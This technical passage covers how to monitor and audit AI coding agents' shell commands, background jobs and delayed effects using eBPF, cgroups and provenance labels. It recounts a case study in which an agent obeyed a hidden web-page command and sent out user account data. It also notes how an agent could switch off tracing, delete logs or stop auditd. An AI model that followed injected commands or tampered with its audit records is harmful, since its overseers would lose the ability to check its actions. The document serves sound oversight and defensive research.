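More frequent snapshots help only partly. A harness that runs each command separately can take a snapshot between `npm ci` and `npm test`, but not between two commands in a pipeline. The operating system can notify a monitor of each file change as it happens, but the notifications that Wong and Chen's monitor receives don't identify the process responsible. Wong and Chen therefore record each change as an event in the session without attributing it to a command.

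The kernel's record of opened files can help identify which process changed `test.log`. If only process 4108 opened the file for writing, `tee` made the change. If a test worker also opened it for writing, the source of the change remains unclear, because the record doesn't show which process wrote which bytes.

### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends kernel recording to include the model's instructions. It uses eBPF to observe both an agent's system calls and its conversation with the model, and requires no changes to the agent's code.

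The conversation is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads it inside the agent's process. It attaches to the functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption, and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces. Other eBPF programs record program launches, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel tracks each new process and passes on only events from the agent and its descendants.

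AgentSight then uses three signals to link the model's replies to system events:

- *Process lineage* links an event to the agent if a chain of parent processes leads back to it.
- *Time* links a reply to events that follow it within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Argument matching* looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the arguments of later system calls.

A second language model reads the combined record and explains whether anything looks wrong.

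The researchers measured AgentSight's overhead with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured it on similar tasks, with a newer version of Claude Code and five runs each.

| Task | Added time, Zheng and colleagues | Added time, Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% |
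| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets average 2.9%. With so few runs, the differences between tasks may be due to chance, but the overhead is clearly far lower than strace's.

Zheng and colleagues also present three case studies. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified an attack. In another case, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model traced the waste to this loop. In the last, six Claude Code agents worked as a team on one project and produced 3,153 events after merging. The agents sometimes had to wait for one another because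 they were competing for locked files, and the researchers concluded that clearer roles could save time and money.

These cases show that the method can work, but they don't give an error rate. Zheng and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the three signals together establish causes definitively. Wong and Chen's false match shows that a similar combination of timing and arguments can pick the wrong process, although AgentSight's use of lineage makes that less likely.

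According to Bao and colleagues, each signal has limits. AgentSight records only the agent's own process tree, so it misses a command that the agent schedules and the system's scheduler runs an hour later. An hour is also far longer than the time window, and matching text can only suggest that two events involve the same file. Cui and colleagues note that AgentSight's design doesn't specify how to connect a file the agent wrote to an unrelated program that reads it later. Both groups built systems that make such connections by attaching provenance labels to files and processes.

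The second model is another weak point. Bühler and colleagues apply fixed rules to the system calls instead of having a language model judge the agent's logs, because a model's answers vary, it can miss details, and text in a tool's output can mislead it.

AgentSight has a more basic limitation with compound commands, because it links events to a model reply and all seven commands in the example come from one reply. A checker still has to match the processes to the syntax tree to find out which command did what. If `npm ci` takes a minute, `git add` also starts long after the time window has closed, so only lineage and arguments can link it to the reply.

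### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent usually runs with its user's permissions, so it can change whatever the user can. `set +x` turns off the shell trace, and `trap - DEBUG` removes the DEBUG trap. If the trace file is in the project directory, the agent can edit or delete it, and could delete it by accident with a cleanup command such as `rm -f *.log`.

Wong and Chen's system can save a list of hashes to reveal later changes to its records, but they warn that this doesn't stop an attacker who can write to both the records and the list. So the list has to be stored where the agent can't write to it.

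The kernel is a better place to record commands, because an ordinary program can't avoid system calls or unload an administrator's eBPF program. This protection depends on the agent's permissions, since an agent with administrator rights on the same machine could stop auditd or edit its files. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads their monitor are trustworthy, and that the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel.

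Bühler and colleagues run the agent in a virtual machine and copy the records out when the run ends. Until then, the records are on the machine the agent is using. Sending each record to another machine as soon as it is created leaves less time for tampering, and an agent that later gains administrator rights can't change the copies already sent. The receiving machine also needs restricted access, because the records may contain passwords and source code that the agent handled.

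## What happens to a command that is sent to the background?

The deployment is the hardest of the agent's four claims to check. The command string returns status 0 whatever `deploy.sh` does, and the script's output goes to a file outside the log entry. The script produces an exit status when it ends, but only its parent process can collect it, and the parent may have exited by then.

### From launch to exit status

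Here is the last command of the example, without `nohup` for now:

```
./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>&1 &
```

It goes through five stages.

1. **Launch.** Bash creates a copy of itself as a new process, say number 4130, and stores the number in the variable `$!`. The original shell then moves on.
2. **Start.** The copy opens `deploy.log`, directs its output there and asks the kernel to run `deploy.sh` in its place. If this works, process 4130 is now the script.
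3. **Running.** The script does its work and may start other programs, which become its children.
4. **End.** The script exits with a status, or a signal kills it. The kernel frees its memory but keeps its number and status for the parent. A process in this state is a *zombie*.
5. **Collection.** The parent shell collects the status, and Bash remembers it in case a later command asks for it.

The command that asks for it is `wait`:

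```
./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>&1 &
pid=$!
wait "$pid"; echo "deploy status: $?"
```

Without a process number, `wait` waits for all the shell's background jobs and then returns 0, even if every job failed. A status of 0 from `./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>&1 & wait` therefore proves that the script ended, but not that it succeeded.

The `wait` also has to run in the shell that started the job. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compiles 599 operations to measure what coding agents can do under different permission settings. The `wait` operation requires the agent to collect a child's exit status of 7 in the child's parent shell and save it to a file. Anthropic says Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so a `wait` in the agent's next tool call runs in the wrong shell. Bash then returns 127, the same status it uses for a program it can't find, and someone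 reading the log could wrongly conclude that `deploy.sh` didn't exist.

### When the script doesn't exist

If there is no `deploy.sh`, perhaps because `cd app` failed and the shell is in the wrong directory, the launch still works because Bash only has to copy itself. The command fails a moment later, after the original shell has continued.

With `nohup` in front, as in the example, the copy opens `deploy.log` and becomes `nohup`, which then tries to run the script. When that fails, `nohup` writes an error message and exits with status 127. Because of `2>&1`, the message goes to `deploy.log`:

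```
nohup: failed to run command './deploy.sh': No such file or directory
```

The harness's entry contains no error. Bash has the exit status, 127, but nothing in the command string retrieves it, so it is lost when the shell exits. After that, `deploy.log` may contain the only evidence that the deployment never began.

The log entry shows status 0 in all six of these cases:

| What happened | How the job ended | What `deploy.log` may contain |
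|---|---|---|
| The script doesn't exist | Status 127, from `nohup` | An error message from `nohup` |
| The script lacks execute permission | Status 126, from `nohup` | An error message from `nohup` |
| The script failed halfway | Usually a nonzero status | Output up to the failure |
| A signal killed the script | The number of the signal | Output up to that point, with no explanation |
| The script is still running | It hasn't | Output so far |
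| The script succeeded | Status 0 | All its output |

An empty `deploy.log` fits any of the last four cases. Some scripts print nothing. Many programs hold their output in memory when they write to a file and save it in large blocks, so a program can run for minutes before any text appears. If SIGKILL ends the program, the unsaved text is lost. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the same problem in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, where some programs showed no output until they ended. OpenDev now runs background commands in a *pseudo-terminal*, a software imitation of a terminal, because programs usually print to a terminal line by line.

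The `>` operator empties `deploy.log` each time the command runs, so if the agent fixes the path and tries again, any output from the earlier failure is lost. A reader who finds a success message in the file should compare the file's modification time with the agent's log to see which attempt produced the message.

If Bash can't open `deploy.log`, for example because the directory is read-only, it prints the error to the shell's own error stream rather than to the file. The harness may pick up the error unless it has already stopped reading the stream.

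### What `nohup`, `disown` and `setsid` change

A background process can outlive the shell that started it. If the shell exits first, the kernel gives the process a new parent, usually process 1, the first process on the machine or in the container. When the background process ends, process 1 collects its exit status and normally discards it.

But the end of the session can also end the job. When a terminal closes, programs that use it may receive a hangup signal, SIGHUP, which kills them by default. The harness may kill the shell's *process group*, a set of processes that can receive a signal together. Or it may shut down the container or sandbox, which kills everything inside. Agents use three commands to protect a job, and each covers only some of these cases:

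| Form | What it changes | What can still end the job |
|---|---|---|
| `./deploy.sh &` | The shell doesn't wait | A hangup, a signal to the group, a sandbox shutdown |
| `nohup ./deploy.sh &` | The script ignores hangups | A signal to the group, a sandbox shutdown |
| `./deploy.sh & disown` | Bash drops the job from its list and won't pass a hangup on to it | A hangup from elsewhere, a signal to the group, a sandbox shutdown |
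| `setsid ./deploy.sh &` | The script gets its own session and process group, with no terminal | A signal to the script itself, a sandbox shutdown |

None of the three records how the job ended, and two of them make the status harder to get. After `disown`, `wait` can no longer find the job and returns 127, although the shell is still its parent. When an agent starts `setsid` in the background of an interactive shell, `setsid` has to create a second process for the script, and the first process exits with 0 at once. Since `$!` holds the first process's number, `wait "$!"` returns 0 when the deployment has barely begun.

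`nohup` saves output to a file called `nohup.out` only when the output would otherwise go to a terminal. Many harnesses read output through a pipe instead, so if the agent leaves out the redirection, `nohup` creates no file and the script's output goes to the harness for as long as the harness reads it. In a session that stays open, that output can appear in the entry for a later command. A harness that reads until every process has closed the pipe will wait for the whole deployment to finish, despite the `&`.

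The harness's settings can determine whether a background job survives. Chen and colleagues tested a `nohup` worker in a version of Codex from August 2026. In Full Access mode, they started the worker from a Bash session with a terminal and job control, and it kept running after the launching command had finished and Codex had released the process. In the two modes that review risky actions, Codex's default sandbox gives its processes their own numbering, and the kernel kills them all when the sandbox closes. In those modes, the worker could survive only if a reviewer allowed the agent to start it outside the sandbox. Otherwise, an agent's report that "the deployment is running in the background" may soon become false.

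### Why "the process is gone" doesn't mean "it succeeded"

Agents often check on a background job by looking for its process, as in the 2,910 such commands that Boyang Yang and colleagues counted. A typical check might be:

```
while kill -0 "$pid" 2>/dev/null; do sleep 5; done; echo "deployment finished"
```

`kill -0` tests whether a process with that number exists and whether this user is allowed to signal it, without sending a signal. The loop ends and the same message appears whether the script succeeded, failed, was killed, or never started.

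The test can also find a process when the job is over. A zombie still counts as existing, so a script that ended an hour ago can appear to be running if its parent never collected the status. Process numbers also get reused. Linux assigns them in increasing order up to a limit, often 32,768 or about four million, then returns to low numbers that have become free. In a container, the numbering starts again whenever the container restarts. The next day, process 4130 could be an unrelated program, such as a text editor. To identify a process reliably, a record needs the process's number, its start time, and the run of the machine or container it belongs to.

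Searching for a process by name can also match the wrong process. `ps aux | grep deploy.sh` often finds the `grep` command itself, because its arguments contain `deploy.sh`. `pgrep -f deploy.sh` excludes itself, but it can match the shell that the harness started to run the search. In one of Chen and colleagues' operations, a search has to return exactly two worker processes and exclude both the shell and the program observing the test.

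Their 24 operations on processes and jobs are a good model for checking background work. Many of the test workers write *heartbeats*, small updates at regular intervals that show they are still making progress. Here are some of the conditions:

| Operation | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| Keep a worker running with `nohup` | It writes at least two more heartbeats after the launching command has ended and been cleaned up, then exits by itself |
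| Remove a job with `disown` | The job is no longer in the shell's list, and the same process goes on writing heartbeats |
| Pause a worker | The process is in the stopped state and its heartbeats don't advance |
| End a worker with SIGTERM | The same process writes a termination marker and exits |
| End a worker with SIGKILL | The recorded cause is that signal, and the worker did no normal cleanup |
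| Read a process's details | The process is the intended one, so a reused number doesn't count |

Heartbeats can show whether a process is stuck, which a process number can't, because a stuck process still exists. They don't show whether the work will succeed, so the `wait` operation also requires the exit status. Throughout the collection, a successful exit alone doesn't establish that an operation took effect. Chen and colleagues designed these tests to find out what each permission setting makes possible, so the results don't show how often agents misjudge their background jobs.

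### Claude Code's background tasks

A harness can avoid many of these problems by managing background work itself. In Claude Code, the model can set the `run_in_background` option on a shell command. Anthropic says Claude Code then returns a task ID immediately and writes the output to a file, which the model can read while the command runs. A user can also move a running command to the background with a keyboard shortcut.

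By default, a foreground command has two minutes to finish, and the model can ask for up to ten. When the time runs out, Claude Code stops the command only if it begins with `sleep` or the user has turned background tasks off. Otherwise, the command keeps running as a background task. The result includes the timeout, the task ID and the path of the output file.

Suppose `npm ci` takes three minutes in the example string. After two minutes, Claude Code moves the entire string to the background and returns a result, before the tests or the commit have started. They may still run later, but the evidence will be in the task's output file, so a checker that reads only the original result would miss it.

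When Claude Code moves a long-running command to the background, any change of directory in that command doesn't carry over to the next one. For example, if the agent sends `cd app && npm ci` and the installation takes too long, `npm ci` still runs in `app`, but the agent's next command starts in the old directory. Claude Code includes a note about this in the result so that the model doesn't rely on the change.

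How long a task can run depends on who started it and the type of session. A *subagent* is a second agent that the main one starts for part of a job. The `-p` option runs Claude Code without its interactive interface.

| Situation | When Claude Code stops the task |
|---|---|
| Local session with a user | No time limit |
| Unattended session, task started in the background | After 30 minutes, or a time that the model sets, up to two hours |
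| Unattended session, command moved at its timeout | 30 minutes after the move |
| `-p` run with the prompt given as text | The 30-minute defaults become 10 minutes |
| Task started by a foreground subagent | When the subagent's run ends, if not before |
| Task started by a background subagent in a `-p` run | When the whole run exits, if not before |

If a 15-minute deployment starts in the foreground of a `-p` run with a text prompt, Claude Code by default moves it to the background after two minutes and stops it ten minutes later, with three minutes of work left. Claude Code gives the model the reason, and the model can start the command again with a longer limit. But the interrupted deployment may leave some servers with the new version and others with the old one, and running it again may cause harm.

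Claude Code stops a background command if its output passes 5 GB. On macOS and Linux, it also stops background tasks when the system is critically short of memory and the session has been idle for at least 30 minutes. Exiting Claude Code ends the tasks, but moving the whole session to the background keeps them running.

Version 2.1.285 recently introduced the time limit, which applied to every session until version 2.1.288 restricted it to unattended ones. A reader therefore needs the version number to explain why a task in an old log stopped after half an hour.

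Anthropic describes task IDs for commands that Claude Code runs in the background, but the example string puts the script in the background with the shell's own `&`. The string itself runs in the foreground and finishes as soon as the shell has launched `nohup`, so `deploy.sh` presumably gets no task ID. Setting `run_in_background` on a string that ends in `&` doesn't help, because the task can finish while the deployment is still running.

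### How other harnesses handle jobs

Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes five separate tools that Docker's agent software has for starting a job, listing all jobs, viewing a job's output, stopping a job and waiting for one to finish. The wait tool returns the job's exit code and output, even if the job finished before the tool was called. By default it waits for up to 60 seconds. If the job is still running then, the tool returns the output so far with a notice, and a checker should not mistake that for the end of the job. Docker keeps up to 10 MB of output per job and stops all running jobs when the session ends.

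OpenDev marks each background task as running, completed (exit code 0), failed (any other exit code) or killed (by a signal). It recognizes 16 kinds of server command and puts them in the background automatically, because an earlier version used a fixed time limit and kept killing servers that were meant to stay up. Each task gets a seven-character ID and an output file under `/tmp`, a directory that many systems clear when they restart. The agent's tool for reading output returns only the last 100 lines, so an early error in a long deployment may appear only in the file.

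When a command runs past its time limit in Sema Code, a framework that developers can build into other products, the harness hands the whole shell session to a background manager and starts a new shell for the agent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sema Code* that killing the command would discard its partial output and could block later commands. When the job ends, Sema Code adds a notice to the agent's conversation, prompting the model to look at the result. That notice is worth keeping in the log because Sema Code retains only a limited number of old task states.

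Some harnesses run commands in a *terminal multiplexer* such as tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open in the background. The harness types text into the session and reads what appears on the screen. There is no separate channel for exit statuses, so the harness can't return the status of an earlier command. The agent can print a command's status with `echo $?`, but only immediately after the command. Output from a background job can also appear in the middle of another command's output. An advantage is that the shell that started the job stays open, so an agent that saved the process number can still call `wait` an hour later and get the job's real exit status.

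### Do stopped tasks really stop?

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. They ran the test five times per product, in fresh containers with no internet access. A script replaced the language model and issued the product's own tool calls, so the results reflect the harness and not a model's choices. The researchers judged the outcome from the container's process list, not from the harness's reply.

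Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running with process 1 as its new parent. Codex stopped the right process by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Li and colleagues' overall table also lists Claude Code and Gemini CLI as leaving background processes behind.

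They explain the failed stop by what a task ID refers to. It can name a wrapper, the shell that launches the command, instead of the command's own process:

```
4200 bash          (the task ID refers to this process)
└── 4201 npm start
```

If the harness kills only process 4200, the server in process 4201 keeps running. OpenDev avoids this by sending SIGTERM to the whole process group, then SIGKILL if anything is still running five seconds later. That reaches process 4201, but it would miss a program the agent had started with `setsid`, because that program runs in its own group.

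Li and colleagues ran the test only five times per product. They calculate that even five results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so they say only that they saw no exceptions. They also tested only one version of each product, which for Claude Code was 2.1.289. According to Anthropic's current documentation, on macOS and Linux, stopping a task from Claude Code's task menu or exiting the program also stops processes that detached from the task's shell, such as those started with `setsid`. Both accounts can be true, because the experiment tested the tool that the model uses, and Anthropic may also have changed the behavior since. In a log from version 2.1.289, however, a reported stop is weak evidence that the process ended.

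A process that is still running can make an agent's other claims false. For example, if an agent reports that it restarted a server, the old process may still be answering requests with the old code. A leftover process can also keep changing files while later commands run.

The researchers list mistakes that gave them false results until they corrected them, and people checking logs can make the same mistakes. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. When the researchers searched for the newest process, they found the agent's own commands instead of the target, so they recommend putting a distinctive marker in the target's command line. When they searched after the harness had exited, they missed any processes it had cleaned up while exiting.

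### What a harness has to log

For a background job to be checkable, the log has to connect the command in the string to a particular process, and that process to a recorded end. Here is a sufficient record for the deployment, supposing that it failed after seven minutes:

```
job:            b7
source:         tool call 118, command 7 of 7
command:        nohup ./deploy.sh
directory:      /work/app
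process:        4130, started 14:02:11.384, container run 9c1e
program start:  succeeded
output:         /logs/jobs/b7.txt, complete
end:            14:09:47, exit status 1
stopped by:     nobody
still running:  no descendants
```

The source line identifies the simple command, which matters when one string starts several jobs. The start time and container run tell apart processes that were given the same number. "Program start" distinguishes a script that ran and failed from one that didn't exist, which exit status 127 can't do reliably. Each attempt's output needs its own file so that a second attempt can't overwrite the first. The record should also note whether any output is missing.

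The entry for how the job ended should give an exit status or a signal, and the reason if the harness stopped the job. Without the reason, a deployment that hit a time limit looks the same as one that somebody cancelled. The last line covers programs that the script left running. If `deploy.sh` starts a server and exits with 0, the job has ended, but the server could still fail.

A process can record how the job ended only if it is the job's parent at that point. Linux lets a process register as the new parent of any orphaned descendants, in place of process 1. A harness that does this can collect the exit status of `deploy.sh` after the shell has exited, even if the agent used `setsid`, as long as the harness and the script run in the same container. If the harness exits before the job does, the record will have a start but no end, and a checker shouldn't assume either success or failure.

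Where the harness offers none of this, an agent can save the most important line itself:

```
nohup sh -c './deploy.sh; echo "exit status: $?"' > deploy.log 2>&1 &
```

If the script doesn't exist, the last line of `deploy.log` will be `exit status: 127`. If there is no exit status line, the job is still running or something killed the inner shell before it could write the line. To tell which happened, you need the process number, the start time, and a rule for how long to wait. The line covers only what `deploy.sh` did before it exited. If the script scheduled a job for midnight or used a system service to restart the application, other processes do that work, and its result won't appear in `deploy.log` unless they write it there.

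## How can a later effect be traced back to the command that caused it?

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up nightly backups, and at 15:02 the agent sends this string:

```
cat > /work/backup.sh << 'EOF'
#!/bin/sh
tar czf "/backups/app-$(date +%F).tar.gz" /work/app
EOF
chmod +x /work/backup.sh
(crontab -l; echo "0 2 * * * /work/backup.sh") | crontab -
```

The first command writes a backup script, and `chmod` makes it executable. The last line adds an entry to the user's *crontab*, a list of scheduled commands, so the script runs at 2:00 every night. The log entry closes with status 0 about eleven hours before the first backup.

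Cron, the system's scheduler, runs the script at 2:00. According to the manual page *cron(8)*, the operating system starts cron, which loads the crontabs into memory, checks every minute whether a job is due, and mails any output to the crontab's owner. If the disk is full that night, the error message goes to a mailbox, not the agent's log.

Simplified, these are the process trees at the two times:

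```
15:02                              02:00
1 systemd                          1 systemd
└── 3900 harness                   └── 812 cron
    └── 4300 bash                      └── 9051 sh -c /work/backup.sh
        └── 4307 crontab -                 └── 9054 tar czf ...
```

The backup and the agent have only process 1 as a common ancestor, and it is an ancestor of almost everything on the machine, so the process tree can't link them. Timing doesn't help either, because a window long enough to include the backup would also include everything else that ran that afternoon and evening. The path `/work/backup.sh` appears in both trees, which is a useful clue, but it would appear in both even if the developer had replaced the script at 18:00.

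### Services, containers and remote builds

The same break occurs whenever a command passes the work to another program, often a *daemon* (a background program that runs for as long as the machine does).

| Command | What does the work | What links it to the command |
|---|---|---|
| `systemctl restart app` | A process that systemd starts | The service's name |
| `docker run -d app` | A container that Docker's daemon starts | The container ID that the command prints |
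| `gh workflow run deploy.yml` | A remote machine that GitHub assigns | The address of the run, if the command prints it |

A service's name is weak evidence of which command started it, because the name stays the same if somebody else restarts the service a minute later. systemd also gives each start its own *invocation ID*, which a harness can look up and save right after the restart. Docker prints the container's ID by default, but an agent that adds `> /dev/null` discards it.

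For remote jobs, the returned identifier may be the only link between the command and its effect. A program that started a workflow through GitHub's interface used to get an empty reply (code 204), which confirmed that GitHub had accepted the request but didn't identify the run. Developers had to query the list of runs and guess, and two people who started the same workflow at the same time could easily pick each other's run. GitHub's *Workflow dispatch API now returns run IDs* (2026) announced an option that returns the addresses needed to find the run. Since version 2.87.0, GitHub's command-line program also prints the run's address, so logs from before February 2026 probably lack it.

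The harness has to store the identifier somewhere that outlasts its own process. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that can run heavy computations on rented cloud machines. The assistant saves a record of each job in the project's folder, including which machine is running it. If the assistant restarts during a job, it uses the record to find the job and follow it to the end.

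### Control groups

A *control group* is a set of processes that the Linux kernel tracks together, usually to limit their memory or processor time. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its parent's group. Its membership doesn't depend on the parent after that, so it stays in the group even if the parent exits or it starts a new session with `setsid`.

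A harness can therefore give each tool call its own group:

```
mkdir /sys/fs/cgroup/agent/call-118
echo $$ > /sys/fs/cgroup/agent/call-118/cgroup.procs
```

The second line moves the current shell into the new group. It has to run before the agent's string, because moving a process doesn't move any children it already has.

The kernel keeps a field called `populated` for each group. It is 1 while the group or any group inside it contains a live process, and 0 otherwise. A program can ask the kernel to notify it when the value changes. In the seven-command example, the field would stay at 1 until `deploy.sh` and any programs it left running in the group had ended. Zombies don't count as live, so this check avoids one of the problems with `kill -0`, but the field doesn't give an exit status.

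An agent with administrator rights could move its processes to another group. Without those rights, it could do so only with write access to the `cgroup.procs` files of both the destination and the nearest group that contains the old and new locations. Only the harness should have that access.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this to control how much memory agents use. A wrapper intercepts each `bash -c` call, creates a group named after the process number and the time, and moves the command into it. When the command exits, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration and removes the group. The harness needs no changes. To trace later effects, the wrapper would have to keep the group for longer, because a background job may still be running in it. All the commands in a `bash -c` string share one group, so the group identifies the tool call but not which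 simple command caused the effect.

Some containers don't allow a separate group for each call. *TideSand* (2026) met this limit when adapting AgentCgroup for a comparison. Because of the path through which its containers ran commands, it had to treat the whole sandbox as one group, which loses the link to individual calls.

Control groups don't help with the backup, because cron was already running in its own group and the script starts there. They are more useful for services. According to *CGROUPS(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, systemd uses them to track services and user sessions. Once the log shows that the agent restarted `app`, a checker can find that service's processes, but it still needs the invocation ID to determine whose restart created them.

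### Passing an identifier along

A harness can also send an identifier with the command, in an environment variable that child processes inherit. Claude Code does this for developers who use OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, if they turn on the relevant setting. It gives every shell command a variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the current *span*, OpenTelemetry's term for the record of one step. If a program in the command produces spans, they appear under the tool call that started the program.

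This works only if the program supports it. Under OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a program should read the variable when it starts and pass a copy to any programs it launches. Most programs ignore the variable, so `tar` would back up the files without producing a span. A span can also be missing for other reasons. By default, Claude Code continues without an error if it can't deliver its records, and a killed process loses any records it hasn't sent.

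Environment variables don't pass through a daemon, since cron gives its jobs a new environment and a container gets only the variables that the command names. In those cases the identifier has to be part of the request:

```
0 2 * * * AGENT_CALL=118 /work/backup.sh
docker run -d --label agent-call=118 app
gh workflow run deploy.yml -f agent_call=118
```

The first line is a crontab entry. cron passes the whole command to `sh -c`, so a kernel record of the shell starting at 2:00 contains `AGENT_CALL=118` even if the script ignores the variable. Docker stores the label with the container and can search for it later. The GitHub line works if the workflow defines an input called `agent_call`.

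An identifier is easy to copy by accident. If the developer duplicates the crontab entry to schedule their own job, that job will carry the agent's identifier. OpenTelemetry warns that other programs and users may be able to read environment variables, so the identifier shouldn't contain anything secret.

### Provenance labels

Provenance labels don't need the cooperation of cron, `tar` or the agent. A monitor in the kernel puts a label on the agent's process and passes it on whenever a labeled process or file affects another. Cui and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, Agent-Warden, with eBPF. It has four rules:

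1. **Parent to child.** A new process inherits its parent's label, and keeps it when it switches to running another program.
2. **Process to file.** When a labeled process writes to a file, the file gets the label. Renaming the file doesn't remove it, because Agent-Warden attaches the label to the *inode*, the file system's record of the file, and not to its name.
3. **File to process.** When an unlabeled process reads from a labeled file, the process gets the label.
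4. **Child to parent at exit.** When a labeled child process ends, its parent gets the label.

Agent-Warden applies the rules for reading and writing only after an operation succeeds, so a refused write doesn't label the file.

The researchers also state the rules as an equation. A row of ones and zeros, τ, shows which processes and files have the label. For each event, a table C contains a single 1, in the row of whatever passes the label on and the column of whatever receives it:

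```
τ(next) = τ OR (τ ⊗ C)
```

The symbol ⊗ stands for matrix multiplication with ones and zeros. If there are three items, `bash`, `backup.sh` and cron, and only `bash` is labeled, τ is (1, 0, 0). If `bash` writes `backup.sh`, τ ⊗ C is (0, 1, 0) and the new τ is (1, 1, 0). If cron had written it, τ ⊗ C would be all zeros and τ would not change. The equation can only add labels.

Here is the backup under these rules:

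| Time | Event | What gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| 15:02 | The labeled harness starts `bash` | `bash` |
| 15:02 | `bash` starts `cat`, which writes the script | `cat` and `backup.sh` |
| 15:02 | `bash` starts `crontab`, which writes the new schedule | `crontab` and the schedule file |
| By 15:03 | cron reads the changed schedule | cron |
| 02:00 | cron starts a shell, which reads `backup.sh` | The shell |
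| 02:00 | The shell starts `tar`, which writes the archive | `tar` and the archive |

A checker traces the archive by following the table upwards to `tar`, the shell, cron, the schedule file and finally the agent's `crontab` command. The script's label shows that the agent helped write the instructions and also scheduled them.

### Agent-Warden's test

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden with a similar chain. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent hadn't started, then read the renamed file with `cat` and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, recorded nothing after the rename. Agent-Warden linked the monitoring script's log to the agent.

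The researchers ran the test 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the labels. All 120 runs produced the expected chain. They had designed the task to produce that chain, so the result shows that Agent-Warden applies its rules reliably, but it doesn't show how often the rules give the right answer in ordinary work.

To measure the slowdown, they ran 1,000 cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time, averaged over 90 rounds. The lowest figure, 0.2%, had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it can't be distinguished from no slowdown.

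A nightly backup is harder to trace than this test because the delay is longer. In the run that the researchers plot over time, the delayed read came tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Agent-Warden loses a file's label if the machine restarts, or if the kernel runs short of memory and drops its working copy of the inode, and either could happen between 15:02 and 2:00. The researchers suggest storing labels on disk with the files, which would take extra time.

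Agent-Warden also doesn't follow data through pipes or sockets. This matters little for pipes inside an agent's command string, since both sides of `npm test | tee test.log` inherit the label from the shell. But `docker run` sends its request to the daemon through a socket, so the container wouldn't get the label that way.

### AgentLoupe

AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues, does label sockets. Like AgentSight, it reads the agent's conversation with the model from inside the agent's process. When it detects a new, independent prompt, it assigns the next number in a sequence as a *chain ID* and uses that ID as the label. Agent-Warden's equation records only whether an item is linked to the agent, while a chain ID also shows which request the item is linked to. One request can produce many command strings, so a checker still has to match processes to the syntax tree.

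Suppose the developer's backup request gets chain ID 41. When the agent's processes write `backup.sh` and the schedule file, both files are labeled 41. cron gets the label when it opens the schedule file and passes it to the shell that runs the script. A process that executes a labeled file also gets that file's label. Each recorded event includes its chain ID, so a search for 41 returns the request, the two files, the 2:00 run and the archive.

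Bao and colleagues report two case studies. In the first, which had 165 log entries, a session created a script and a schedule, and AgentLoupe linked the scheduler's later activity, including a network connection, to that session. In the second, which had 126 entries, one session changed the project's instruction file for agents, and an independent session later acted on the change. AgentLoupe gave the two sessions separate chains and recorded that the file connected them. Neither case involved a container or a service. The labels are in one machine's memory, so a remote build server wouldn't receive them.

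The researchers measured AgentLoupe's slowdown in the same five-run comparison with Claude Code that they used for AgentSight:

| Task | Without | With AgentLoupe | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.1 s | 174.7 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.4 s | 108.4 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 23.0 s | 24.8 s | 7.7% |

With labels off and only the recording on, the added times were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%. The negative figure is a sign of how much the runs varied. These figures aren't comparable with Agent-Warden's, which come from an artificial workload with no model in it.

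### When labels spread too far

The main objection to labels is that they attribute too much to the agent. In the backup case, cron has the label from 15:03 onwards. If it runs 40 jobs that night, all 40 inherit the label under Agent-Warden's rules, and so do the files they write, although the agent scheduled only one of the jobs.

Agent-Warden's exit rule can spread the label further. Suppose the developer runs `grep TODO *` in a terminal and one of the files is the agent's work. `grep` gets the label when it reads the file, and the developer's shell gets it when `grep` ends. Every command the developer then runs in that terminal counts as a descendant of the agent's work. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can create false links if the parent never uses the child's output. They keep it because otherwise an agent could break the link by working through short-lived processes. They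 also note that if a child has lost its original parent, the rule may label systemd instead. By the first rule, every service that systemd started afterwards would inherit the label.

Security researchers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. *HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks on company networks, calls it *dependency explosion*, in which the analysis treats each input to a long-running process as a cause of everything the process later produces. It is equally possible to miss a real connection. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) points out that a missing event can break a real causal chain, while an incorrect one can implicate a harmless process.

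AgentLoupe has several guards against false links. It has no exit rule, so the developer's `grep` wouldn't label the shell. Each independent prompt starts a new chain, with a pointer to the old one if the process already had a label. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from one session can't replace a label from another. AgentLoupe still records the transfers it blocks so that a person can review them. Users can also set labels to expire or use a blacklist to exclude items.

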